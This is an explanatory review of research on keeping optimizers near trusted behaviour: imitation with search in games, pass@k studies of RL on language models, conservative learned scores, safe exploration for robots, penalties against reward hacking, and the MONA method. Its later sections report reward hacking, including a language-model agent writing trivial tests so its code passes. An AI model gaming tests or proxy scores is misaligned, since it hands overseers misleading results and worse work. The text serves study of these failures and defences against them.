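Jacob and colleagues found that programs can become much stronger while staying close to human play, even though Move 37 suggests that strength requires unusual moves. In chess, they began with Maia, a set of models that imitate online players of particular ratings. Like the networks in *Transcendence*, the weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they imitate, but the strongest model plays worse than the people it imitates in all but the fastest games.

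Jacob and colleagues added a search through possible continuations. The search favors moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves to which the human model gives high probability. The bonus works approximately like a KL penalty, and a larger bonus keeps the search closer to human play.

The strongest Maia model predicted 53.2% of the moves of players at its own level without search, 54.3% with search and a moderate bonus, and 52.4% with search and a small bonus. For a model of professional Go play, the corresponding figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. In most of the settings tested, search made the programs stronger and more human-like, and in some, the model with search won more than 90% of games against the model without it. A likely reason is that people plan ahead, and a model that learns one move at a time captures their habits better than their planning.

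The team also tested their program on a version of Diplomacy without messages, in which seven players cooperate and compete. With a fairly strong penalty, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weak penalty, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Staying near human play can help in a game like this because other players may cooperate better with someone who behaves in familiar ways.

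These results are compatible with move 37 because the imitators started well below the best human players. Planning with familiar moves closed much of that gap, so there was little need for strange ones. Jacob and colleagues were trying to match strong human play, not surpass it, and they didn't test their programs against people. They note that programs such as AlphaZero, which learned without a human model, play at a superhuman level but often in ways that people find hard to understand. For a drug project, this suggests that better planning with known methods could achieve a lot before any unprecedented step is needed, though it doesn't show that those methods could produce a cure.

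### What a language model could already produce

A language model also starts as an imitator, since it learns to continue human text. Developers often then train it further with *reinforcement learning* (RL) on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems that the *base model*, the model before RL, could already solve occasionally.

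Researchers usually measure this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. RL could improve a model on problem A but make it lose a rare solution to problem B.

| Model | Success on A per attempt | Success on B per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
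| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

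Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They checked 25 questions from one school mathematics set, and the base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Random typing would eventually produce any solution, which limits what pass@k can establish, but Yue and colleagues answer that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

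RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it. In some of Yue and colleagues' experiments, the model attempted each problem in batches of 8. A solution as rare as move 37 would appear in only about 1 in 1,250 such batches. AlphaGo, by contrast, could search ahead and estimate its chance of winning before it committed to a move.

Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, didn't preserve the range of problems it could solve. With the penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it. They tried only one penalty strength, so this is weak evidence about KL penalties in general. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, known as *distillation*, did expand the set of problems a model could solve. But distillation works by supplying new examples, and people can't supply examples of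 a cure they haven't found.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by tracking individual questions. Within the number of attempts they allowed, more questions lost a verified solution after RL than gained one.

### The reply from longer training

The best-known reply is ProRL, a recipe for much longer RL training that Nvidia researchers published in 2025. They reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve, especially where the base model is weak. If so, the earlier experiments may have been too short.

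Later tests on mathematics and physics give this claim limited support. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects mathematics problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. The model released with ProRL did poorly on them, even with 1,024 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. A gain could come from finishing more answers within the length limit, from being right more often after finishing, or from solving new problems. Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Newly solved problems, minus the reverse cases where RL lost a solution, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. Of 121 physics problems that only the RL models had solved at first, the starting models solved 87 when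 given 56 more attempts.

For ProRL v2, a later version of the Nvidia recipe, the whole physics gain at the model's own length limit came from finishing answers within that limit. However, Yang's definition is strict because it excludes problems on which the starting model sometimes ran out of space. If those that the starting model never got right are counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's net gain in newly solved problems rises to 6.7 points.

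*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports Yang's view that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, the paper acknowledges that sustained training may modestly improve reasoning.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to competition problems, but took the next token (a word or part of a word) from its RL-trained counterpart wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain.

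With 256 attempts, this combination solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL model solved 61.4%. The combination uses more compute per attempt because it runs both models at every step. Still, the result shows that a system can become much more accurate while keeping more of the base model's variety than the RL model did.

### Familiar steps in a long chain

Some experiments from 2026 found larger expansions in the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model never solved in 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during RL, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve problems it used to solve. The total number of problems a model can solve can therefore fall even when it has learned to solve new ones.

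The gain was much clearer in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. RL raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. The RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model didn't, and failed only one that the starting model had solved.

RL also went beyond the base model in tasks with many steps, where an agent acts, sees the result and acts again, for instance by running code. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), RL agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts rose. But when both started from the same point in a programming task, the RL model's next action was better only 46.8% of the time. That rose to 67.3% after the researchers inserted an error.

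Zhu and colleagues found that the RL model's individual actions were nearly as plausible under the base model as the base model's own actions. However, the base model would hardly ever have combined them into the same complete runs. For each successful run, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the RL model to that under the base model. This averaged about 228 for the RL model's runs and 26 for the base model's.

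One explanation, from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that a small improvement in each step can make a long solution reachable, because the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. If a solution has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 56 million attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 95% makes that about 1 in 13. Before the improvement, the model could already do every step, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the complete solution.

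This accounts for part of the disagreement. On short problems, a few hundred attempts by the base model may find most of the solutions that RL would make reliable. On long problems, RL can produce solutions that the base model would practically never reach, even if RL adds no new kind of step. A conservative planner that checked each step separately would allow many of these solutions, along with any harmful ones made from equally familiar steps.

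The agents' advantage also depended on having enough turns. With few turns, it shrank and sometimes reversed, which fits the finding that they were better at recovering from errors than at avoiding them. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is a risk wherever actions are irreversible. The ability to fix mistakes is useful when writing code, for example, but doesn't help when a drug has permanent effects.

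Rewarding intermediate steps can help a model reach solutions it rarely produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model had about a 0.5% chance per attempt of producing a target movie quote. RL failed when it rewarded only the complete quote, but a reward for partial progress raised the success rate to nearly 50%. The base model could already produce the quote, with about a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. In a mathematics task, rewards for each correct step raised a model's success rate to over 90%.

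The designers had to know the quote or the steps in advance to give these rewards. For an undiscovered cure, they would have to reward signs of progress instead, such as how strongly a molecule binds to its target, but a molecule can bind strongly without curing the disease.

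## Experiments on searching for new designs with a learned score

A laboratory can measure how strongly a few thousand molecules bind to a target, then fit a model that predicts the binding of molecules nobody has made. This prediction is a *learned score*, an estimate of how good a candidate is from a model fitted to past data. A computer can use it to search through millions of candidates without anyone making them, and engineers use the same approach for proteins, materials and robots. The aim is usually to find a design better than every example in the data, whereas game-playing and language models can succeed by making familiar choices more reliably.

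### Where an unrestrained search ends

*Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes the general problem using proteins, which are chains of amino acids. A protein can have a new sequence but fold and work like known ones, which may be enough to avoid a patent. It can also have a new structure, or a property value nobody has observed, such as brighter fluorescence than any known protein. Novelty also varies in degree, from a melting point one degree higher to "radical novelty", such as catalysing a reaction no known protein can catalyse. The first cure for Parkinson's disease would probably be nearer the radical end. Fannjiang and Listgarten think that machine learning may already be close to reliable for modest improvements, but that radical novelty is much harder to reach.

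Like the screwdriver classifier, the model is least trustworthy away from its training data, which is where a search for new property values has to go. Designers would like to train the model to be accurate on the designs the search will propose, but they can't know which designs those are until they have a model to search with. Fannjiang and Listgarten call this mismatch *feedback covariate shift*, in which the new designs depend on the data that trained the model.

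The search also selects for overestimates, and a more thorough search finds larger ones. Suppose a million candidates are all equally good, and the model's estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. The highest estimate will typically be nearly 5 units too high. With only a hundred candidates, it would be about 2.5 units too high.

*Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) includes a simple example with one adjustable number and a true quality curve with two peaks. A small neural network was trained on data from only half the range. The network's score continued to rise in a region where the true quality fell rapidly to zero, so a search for the highest score led to worthless designs.

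The same thing happens with larger problems. *Gradient ascent* is a search that repeatedly adjusts a design in the direction that raises its score fastest. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tracked the true quality of designs during gradient ascent. With an ordinary learned score, the search produced good designs if it stopped after the right number of steps, but further steps soon made the designs worse. Designers who have only the old data can't see the true quality, so they don't know when to stop.

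### Lowering the score where the search drifts

Trabucco and colleagues deal with this by changing the score and leaving the search alone. Their method, Conservative Objective Models, works as follows:

1. Take a tested design and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current score, to see where a search from that design would end up.
2. Adjust the model to fit the measured results, while also lowering the scores of designs the search reached and raising the scores of tested designs.
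3. Repeat with other tested designs until training ends.
4. Start from the best tested design, climb the finished score for 50 steps, and propose the result.

The final search takes the same number of steps as the practice searches, so it should stay in the region where training has already lowered the scores.

In the second step, the model minimizes

½ × mean of (f(x) − y)² + α × (mean f of drifted designs − mean f of tested designs),

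where f(x) is the learned score of a tested design x, y is its measured result, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose a laboratory has tested doses of 0, 1 and 2 and measured benefits of 0, 1 and 2. In reality, the benefit never rises above 2. The learned score is a straight line, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the practice searches always end at a dose of 5. The best line then has a slope of 1 − 6α.

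| α | Slope of the score | Score at dose 5 (true benefit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

With no penalty, the model greatly overestimates the benefit of dose 5. At 0.15, it underestimates the benefit, but the score still rises with the dose, so the search can leave the data. At 0.2, the score falls as the dose rises, so a search that starts from dose 2 moves back towards zero. Trabucco and colleagues describe the same two failures more generally, saying that if α is very small, the model may not be conservative, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the data at all.

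The penalty depends on where the search goes, not on how good the designs there are. If dose 5 really had a benefit of 5, the same three measurements would give the same table, and a penalty of 0.2 would make the search reject the best dose.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the designs the search finds will on average score no higher than their true quality, though a single design can still score far too high. The proof relies on assumptions about how smoothly the true quality and the learned score vary.

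### Keeping candidates likely under the data

Brookes and colleagues restrict the candidates instead of the score. They train one model to give the probability p(x) of each design x in the data, which serves as the base distribution. The learned score supplies a second quantity, P(success | x), the probability that x meets the designers' target. Their method, conditioning by adaptive sampling, aims to draw designs with probability proportional to

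p(x) × P(success | x).

A design therefore has to look both familiar and promising. If the data model assigns one design a millionth of the probability it assigns another, the less familiar design can rank higher only if its chance of success is more than a million times the other's.

Almost no design drawn from the data model will meet an ambitious target, so the method raises the target in stages. It starts with an easy target, draws designs from a search model, and gives the most weight to those that are likely to meet the target and are probable under the data model. It then refits the search model to the weighted designs, raises the target to a high value among the latest scores, and repeats. At every stage, it corrects for how far the search model has moved from the data model, so the data model's constraint on the search doesn't weaken over successive rounds.

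The target affects how far the method departs from the data. Suppose the learned score predicts a brightness of 1 for a familiar protein and 4 for a strange one, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the data model makes the strange protein a thousandth as probable as the familiar one. If success means a brightness of at least 2, the familiar protein has a 16% chance of success and the strange one 98%, so the method favors the familiar protein by about 160 to 1. If success means at least 6, the familiar protein's chance falls to about 3 in 10 million and the strange one's to 2.3%, so the method favors the strange protein by about 80 to 1. Raising the target therefore produces stranger proposals even when the data model stays the same, and those proposals depend more heavily on the learned score being right.

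In the two-peaked example, the method settled near one of the peaks, and its most probable design was actually better than the design with the highest learned score. Brookes and colleagues also tried the method with a score trained on data from the whole range, and the data model didn't restrict the search too much. But they acknowledge that a model of past data can mislead a search in other cases.

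Their larger test used fluorescent proteins. Nobody knows the true brightness of a protein that no one has made, so they fitted one model to real measurements and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained learned scores of a different kind on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth, and compared their method with seven others. Their method found the brightest proteins, and the ones it scored highest also tended to be the brightest by that measure. Three methods that used no model of the data went wrong because they only raised the learned score. The result supports the method, but the training proteins were so dim that a search could do well without surpassing the brightest proteins already known.

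### What restraint gained and what it cost

Trabucco and colleagues compared both remedies with unrestrained gradient ascent and other methods on seven tasks from a 2021 benchmark. Each method proposed 128 designs per task. Existing measurements, simulators and other trained models supplied the true scores, so no designs had to be made. The best of the 128 designs from Conservative Objective Models beat the best previously tested design on all seven tasks, and no other method did this. For the controller of a simulated hopping robot, which has 5,126 adjustable numbers, its best design scored about 1.3 times as high as the next best method's.

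The median design is a better guide for anyone who can't test 128 proposals. On six of the tasks, the medians were as follows.

| Task | Best tested design | Unrestrained search | Conservative Objective Models | Conditioning by adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 | 0.111 |
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 | 0.428 |
| DNA sequence, 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.572 |
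| Shape of the robot Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 | 0.384 |
| Shape of the robot D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 | 0.753 |
| Hopping controller | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 | 0.015 |

On the three robot tasks, the unrestrained search produced mostly poor designs, and the conservative score prevented much of the damage. On the superconductors and the shorter DNA sequences, the median design was worse with the conservative score than with the unrestrained search. One likely reason for the DNA result is that only 65,536 sequences of 8 letters are possible, so none can be very far from the tested ones. For the superconductors, another trained model supplied the true scores, and it may have shared some errors with the model being searched.

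The typical cautious design also improved little on the data. The median design from Conservative Objective Models was clearly better than the best tested design only on the DNA tasks. The median from conditioning by adaptive sampling was worse than the best tested design on all six tasks, although its best of 128 was better on every task except the hopping controller. Trabucco and colleagues point out that it is hard to model which designs are valid when each has many adjustable parts. These results show that the same restraint can help a lot on one task and hurt on another, and designers who have only the old data can't easily tell which kind of task they face. The rankings are from 2021, so they don't establish which method is best today.

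These methods also offer no simple rule for how strong the restraint should be. The best α depends on the scale of the measurements, so Trabucco and colleagues set a limit τ on how far the average score of the drifted designs may exceed that of the tested designs, and adjusted α during training to meet it. They used a τ of 0.5 for tasks with continuous settings and 2.0 for DNA and proteins. In the formula, a larger τ allows a larger gap and so less caution, but they report that larger values made the search more stable in the range they tried. This experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much caution is best.

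*CAD-Prompted Generative Models* (2024) used an image generator to produce pictures of bikes guided by a drawing from computer-aided design software, with the weight on the drawing ranging from 0.35 to 1. At 0.35, novelty ratings were not significantly different from those without the drawing, but at 0.51 and above they were significantly lower. The drawings also made the bikes look more feasible. Novelty therefore seems to start falling somewhere between 0.35 and 0.51, which suggests that mild restraint may barely reduce it. These were ratings of pictures, though, and a bike that looks feasible might not work.

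*Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (2021), a review, describes the same conflict more broadly. Generators trained to mimic existing designs produce realistic results, but are rewarded for staying within the part of the design space that engineers have already explored. CreativeGAN, one of the methods it covers, widens the range of examples the generator learns from by adding unusual features to typical designs.

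Designers can sometimes make a learned score useful further from its training data without simply loosening the penalty. Fannjiang and Listgarten recommend building in knowledge that doesn't come from that data, such as the physical constraints on a protein's shape. That knowledge is just as true far from the data, so a model that uses it should stay accurate further out. This could help with a new molecule if scientists understood the biology well, but they often don't know precisely how changing a protein's structure affects its function.

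Designers can also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that turn a prediction into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Fannjiang and others have extended it to designs that a search chooses using the training data. The ranges grow as the designs move away from the data, as they should. But the 90% is an average over many draws of training data and designs, and doesn't apply to any particular protein. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore think these ranges are better suited to choosing a search method than to approving a single design. Someone deciding whether to give a patient a new molecule needs a guarantee about that molecule, which conformal prediction doesn't provide.

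### Widening the boundary by testing at its edge

All of these methods work from a fixed set of past results. If designers can run new tests, they can start with a tight boundary and widen it as they learn. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this while trying never to test anything unsafe. Its intended uses included choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain.

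SafeOpt needs at least one option already known to be safe and, as in local generalization, a limit L on how quickly quality can change between similar options. If a safe option's quality exceeds the safety threshold by a margin m, every option within a distance of m/L must also be safe. For example, suppose a machine's current setting has a margin of 3, and the margin can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. The margin takes at least 3/2 = 1.5 units to fall to zero, so SafeOpt can certify every setting up to 1.5 units away.

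Suppose the algorithm then tests the setting 1.5 units away. The margin there could have been as low as zero, but it turns out to be 1. That certifies another 1/2 = 0.5 units, so the boundary moves out to 2 units from the start. Each test at the edge can therefore extend the boundary, whereas the tightest box around a set of examples can grow only if someone supplies an example outside it.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses the lowest margin plausible given the tests so far. If the margin of 1 could be off by 0.2, the algorithm counts it as 0.8 and certifies only 0.4 more units. It estimates this uncertainty with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value and a likely error for every option. Sui and colleagues note that overly cautious error estimates can slow the algorithm considerably.

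Some tests should widen the boundary, and others should look for the best option inside it. SafeOpt makes two lists, one of options that might let it certify new ones and one of options that might be the best so far, then tests the most uncertain option on either list. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the same procedure to the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft, starting from one set of controller values known to be safe.

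Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe option and eventually finds an option nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. This permits a lot of novelty, because after enough small steps the machine could be running at a setting far from anything people had tried, without anyone having taken a large risk along the way. A drug trial that raises the dose gradually could use the same reasoning.

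The guarantee depends on L being right. If designers assume that the margin falls by at most 2 per unit, a margin of 3 certifies 1.5 units. If the margin can actually fall by 4 per unit, it might run out after 0.75 units, and half of the certified range could be unsafe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* identifies L as a critical setting that most such methods add, and proposes a method that works directly from the statistical model instead. Designers may be able to estimate L for a motor or for the dose of a familiar drug, but estimating it for changes to a molecule is much harder.

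### A better region beyond an unsafe gap

SafeOpt can't reach a safe region if unsafe options completely separate it from the starting region. Suppose settings from 0 to 4 are safe, settings between 4 and 6 are unsafe, and the best setting is at 7. The safety margin is 4 at setting 0 and falls by 1 per unit, but the designers know only that it can't fall by more than 2 per unit. Testing setting 0 therefore certifies settings up to 2. The margin at 2 is 2, so testing there certifies settings up to 3, and testing at 3 extends this to 3.5. Each test halves the remaining distance to 4, so the certified region ends about 0.004 short of 4 after ten tests and never reaches the unsafe gap.

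More accurate measurements wouldn't help. To certify setting 7 from the left side of the gap, a safe setting would need a margin large enough to cover the whole distance, but that margin would also certify setting 5, which is closer and unsafe. With two or more adjustable numbers, the algorithm can sometimes go around an unsafe area, but not if the area completely separates the two regions.

This could matter in the search for a new cure. If a molecule works only after three changes to its structure, and the versions with one or two changes are toxic, a process that has to test every intermediate version won't reach it.

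Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, found a way across such gaps for robots. SafeOpt treats each test as a single event with a result at the end. A robot's movement takes time, however, so people can watch it and intervene before anything goes wrong. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting position until it has explored the connected safe region.
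2. It tries known-safe settings from other starting positions, to learn which positions the robot can recover from and which settings will bring it back.
3. It tries settings anywhere, including ones that may be unsafe. If the robot gets close to a position it might not recover from, GoSafe switches to a backup setting that can rescue it.

If the robot completes a third-stage test without a rescue, the tested setting becomes the start of a new safe region, which GoSafe explores in the same way. GoSafe can test a setting without first showing that the setting is safe, because it has shown that it can stop the test in time. Yudkowsky's *abortable* plans rely on much the same idea.

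Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor rotates an arm to keep a pole hinged to its end upright. They used it to tune two of the controller's parameters. After 20 tests in the first stage and 100 in the second, GoSafe began to search globally. It had to stop most of the tests in this global search early, but it found a second safe region whose best setting was slightly better than anything SafeOpt could have reached. The pole did not fall in any run.

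A rival method that only discourages unsafe tests found a similarly good setting in two runs, one with 28 tests and 10 failures and the other with 18 tests and 7 failures. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed many more tests. The faster method might be a reasonable choice for a pendulum, since a fallen pole does little harm. Baumann and colleagues note, however, that the same failures would severely damage a more fragile robot.

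GoSafe's second stage divides the possible positions and speeds into a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for the grid. When a robot completes a safe run, the same setting is known to be safe from every state it passed through, because what happens next depends only on the current state. Ordinary safe tests therefore provide the backups without extra tests.

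Sukhija and colleagues used this method on a real seven-jointed robot arm that had to follow a path safely. They report considerably better performance than SafeOpt, which could miss the best settings because the arm's safe settings form separate regions. Widmer, Kang and Sukhija (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, extended the method to a four-legged robot with several gaits, which required tuning six numbers. In simulation, the extended method outperformed other safe methods of its kind and had no unsafe interactions. They also used it to tune the real robot.

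These are some of the strongest results for combining safety with novelty, because the researchers ran the new settings on real machines and found some that a strictly local search would have missed. But the method requires measuring the system's state frequently and knowing a limit on how far it can change between measurements, which is easier with a robot than with a patient. Sukhija and colleagues also exclude harm that accumulates, because a run can exceed a limit on total harm even if it was safe both before and after the switch to a backup. Slow liver damage from a drug is an example of such harm.

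## Experiments on restricting actions versus restricting results

People can measure a robot arm's position, so they can tell when it is near a dangerous one. For many other tasks, designers have only a score that usually tracks what they want and a trusted *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They can let a system raise the score as long as it stays close to the trusted policy. "Close" could mean that the system chooses actions with similar probabilities, or that it gets into similar situations. Keeping a system near familiar situations restricts results more than means. Experiments that compare the two kinds of closeness therefore come nearest to testing whether designers can require familiar results and leave the means open.

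### A small change in steering

Suppose that in any second a trusted driver has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of swerving into a ditch that the car can't get out of. A careless driver behaves identically, except that the chance is 1 in 1,000. In any one second, their chances of swerving differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the KL divergence between them is less than 0.01 bits. But after an hour, the trusted driver has about a 0.4% chance of being in the ditch, and the careless driver has about a 97% chance. On average, the careless driver spends 73% of the hour there.

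This difference would barely increase a penalty on actions averaged over the drive, but it would greatly increase a penalty on situations, because the trusted driver is almost never in the ditch. Conversely, a driver who makes many slight corrections where the trusted driver makes a few larger ones takes unfamiliar actions but keeps the car in the same part of the lane. A penalty on situations alone would allow this.

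Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared how well the two kinds of penalty prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score but does worse at the true goal than the trusted policy. They used both theory and simulations. They proved that almost all penalties on action probabilities, including the KL penalty, fail to rule out reward hacking in general. Their counterexample works like the ditch example. The system doubles a small probability of moving into a bad situation it can't leave, and the gain in its score exceeds the penalty.

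### What closeness to familiar situations guarantees

The share of time that a policy spends in each situation is its *occupancy measure*. Researchers can compute it for situations alone or for each combination of a situation and an action. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the score and the true goal have a correlation of r over the combinations that the trusted policy produces. Let S be the system's gain in score over the trusted policy and G its gain in the true goal, each in standard deviations under the trusted policy. They prove that

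G ≥ (S − √((1 − r²)D)) / r,

where D is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two occupancy measures. To calculate D, divide the system's frequency for each combination by the trusted policy's, average this ratio over what the system does, and subtract 1.

For example, if r is 0.8 and the system gains 1 standard deviation in score with D = 1, it must gain at least 0.5 standard deviations in the true goal. If the same gain in score requires D = 4, that minimum falls to −0.25, so the system may have done worse than the trusted policy. The penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, points out.

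The formula requires a very large rise in score to guarantee improvement when a system spends much of its time in situations the trusted policy rarely visits. Suppose a system spends all its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends a millionth of its time. D is then about a million, and with r at 0.8 the score would have to rise by about 600 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. If the trusted policy never visits the situation, D is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can't guarantee an improvement when the only way to achieve it is to do something the trusted policy never does. With current medical practice as the trusted policy, the first recovery from Parkinson's disease would be such a case.

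### Scores in five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks, each with a flawed score and a separate measure of the true goal:

- **Traffic:** The system controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The score is the average speed of all cars, and the true goal is short journeys. Without a penalty, a car stops on the ramp forever, so traffic on the highway flows quickly and the cars behind it never arrive.
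- **Pandemic:** The system sets the level of lockdown. The score omits the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose:** The system gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The score puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants on a small grid. The score also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.
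- **Chatbot:** A small model of human preferences supplies the score, and a larger one stands in for the true goal.

The trusted policies included imitations of a standard model of human driving, an existing insulin controller, and a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies. To penalize unfamiliar situations, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the system's behavior from the trusted policy's, and used its output to estimate how unusual each situation was.

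The table gives the median result on the true goal over five runs with chi-squared penalties at the best strength tested. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations | Penalty on both together | Training on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
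| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The last column shows how much improvement was available, which lets us calculate the share each restriction preserved. In the glucose task, penalizing situations and actions together kept 86% of the improvement achieved by training on the true goal. Penalizing situations alone kept 61%, and penalizing actions alone kept none. A policy could stay close to the trusted controller's actions by giving slightly less insulin each time, yet the patient's glucose would drift far outside the healthy range.

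Penalizing only situations and leaving actions free was the best choice only in the pandemic task. In traffic, it preserved 7% of the available improvement, while the penalty on actions preserved 73%. A KL version of the situations-only penalty had a much better median result in traffic, but its runs varied enormously. These results favor considering situations, but they don't show that designers can safely ignore actions.

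Every penalty prevented most of the available improvement in the pandemic task. The best, the KL penalty on situations alone, allowed about a fifth. The best lockdown policies may lie in situations that the trusted strategies rarely reached, in which case the loss is a result of caution. But the score also left out political downsides, so it may have done too little to steer the system toward those policies.

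The table also makes all the penalties look easier to use than they are, because the researchers chose the strength of each one by checking the true goal. Designers who could do that wouldn't need the flawed score. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength for the combined penalty lowered the result from −1.15 to −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty. In the glucose task, five times the best strength gave −113.3, worse than the trusted policy. In theory, a strong penalty shouldn't make a system worse than the trusted policy, since the system can always avoid the penalty by copying that policy. The cause is probably imperfect training.

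For the chatbot, penalties on actions and on situations are equivalent. The situation is the text so far, which includes every word the model chose, so different actions always lead to different situations, and restricting situations also restricts the means of reaching them. The chatbot's result rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with a KL penalty, but fell to 9.16 when it was trained with no penalty.

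Of the five tasks, the glucose task comes closest to a medical problem where the result is familiar but the system can choose how to reach it. The system found a better way of giving insulin and kept patients nearer the levels that the trusted controller produced. It was probably not entirely free to choose its method, because the information it received about a patient included past insulin doses. The trusted controller already kept patients healthy some of the time, so the experiment shows that a restricted system can reach good, familiar situations more often, which is easier than reaching one for the first time.

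### Steps that an overseer would approve

Designers can also restrict means without requiring them to be familiar. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to train a system so that it plans ahead only in ways that an overseer can follow. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with all the rewards that come after it:

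r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T).

MONA credits it only with

r(t) + a(t),

where r(t) is the immediate reward and a(t) is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program. The overseer checks that each test is correct, but not that the tests cover difficult cases, so thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.1. The agent's program then passes 60% of the thorough tests, earning 0.6, or all the trivial ones, earning 1. Ordinary training uses the total reward from both steps, which is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA bases the reward for writing tests only on the overseer's score, which is 0.1 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier.

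Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, using the same ratings for both methods. The agent wrote simple tests and earned high rewards with ordinary training, but its programs did badly on a hidden set of good tests. It earned lower rewards with MONA but wrote better programs.

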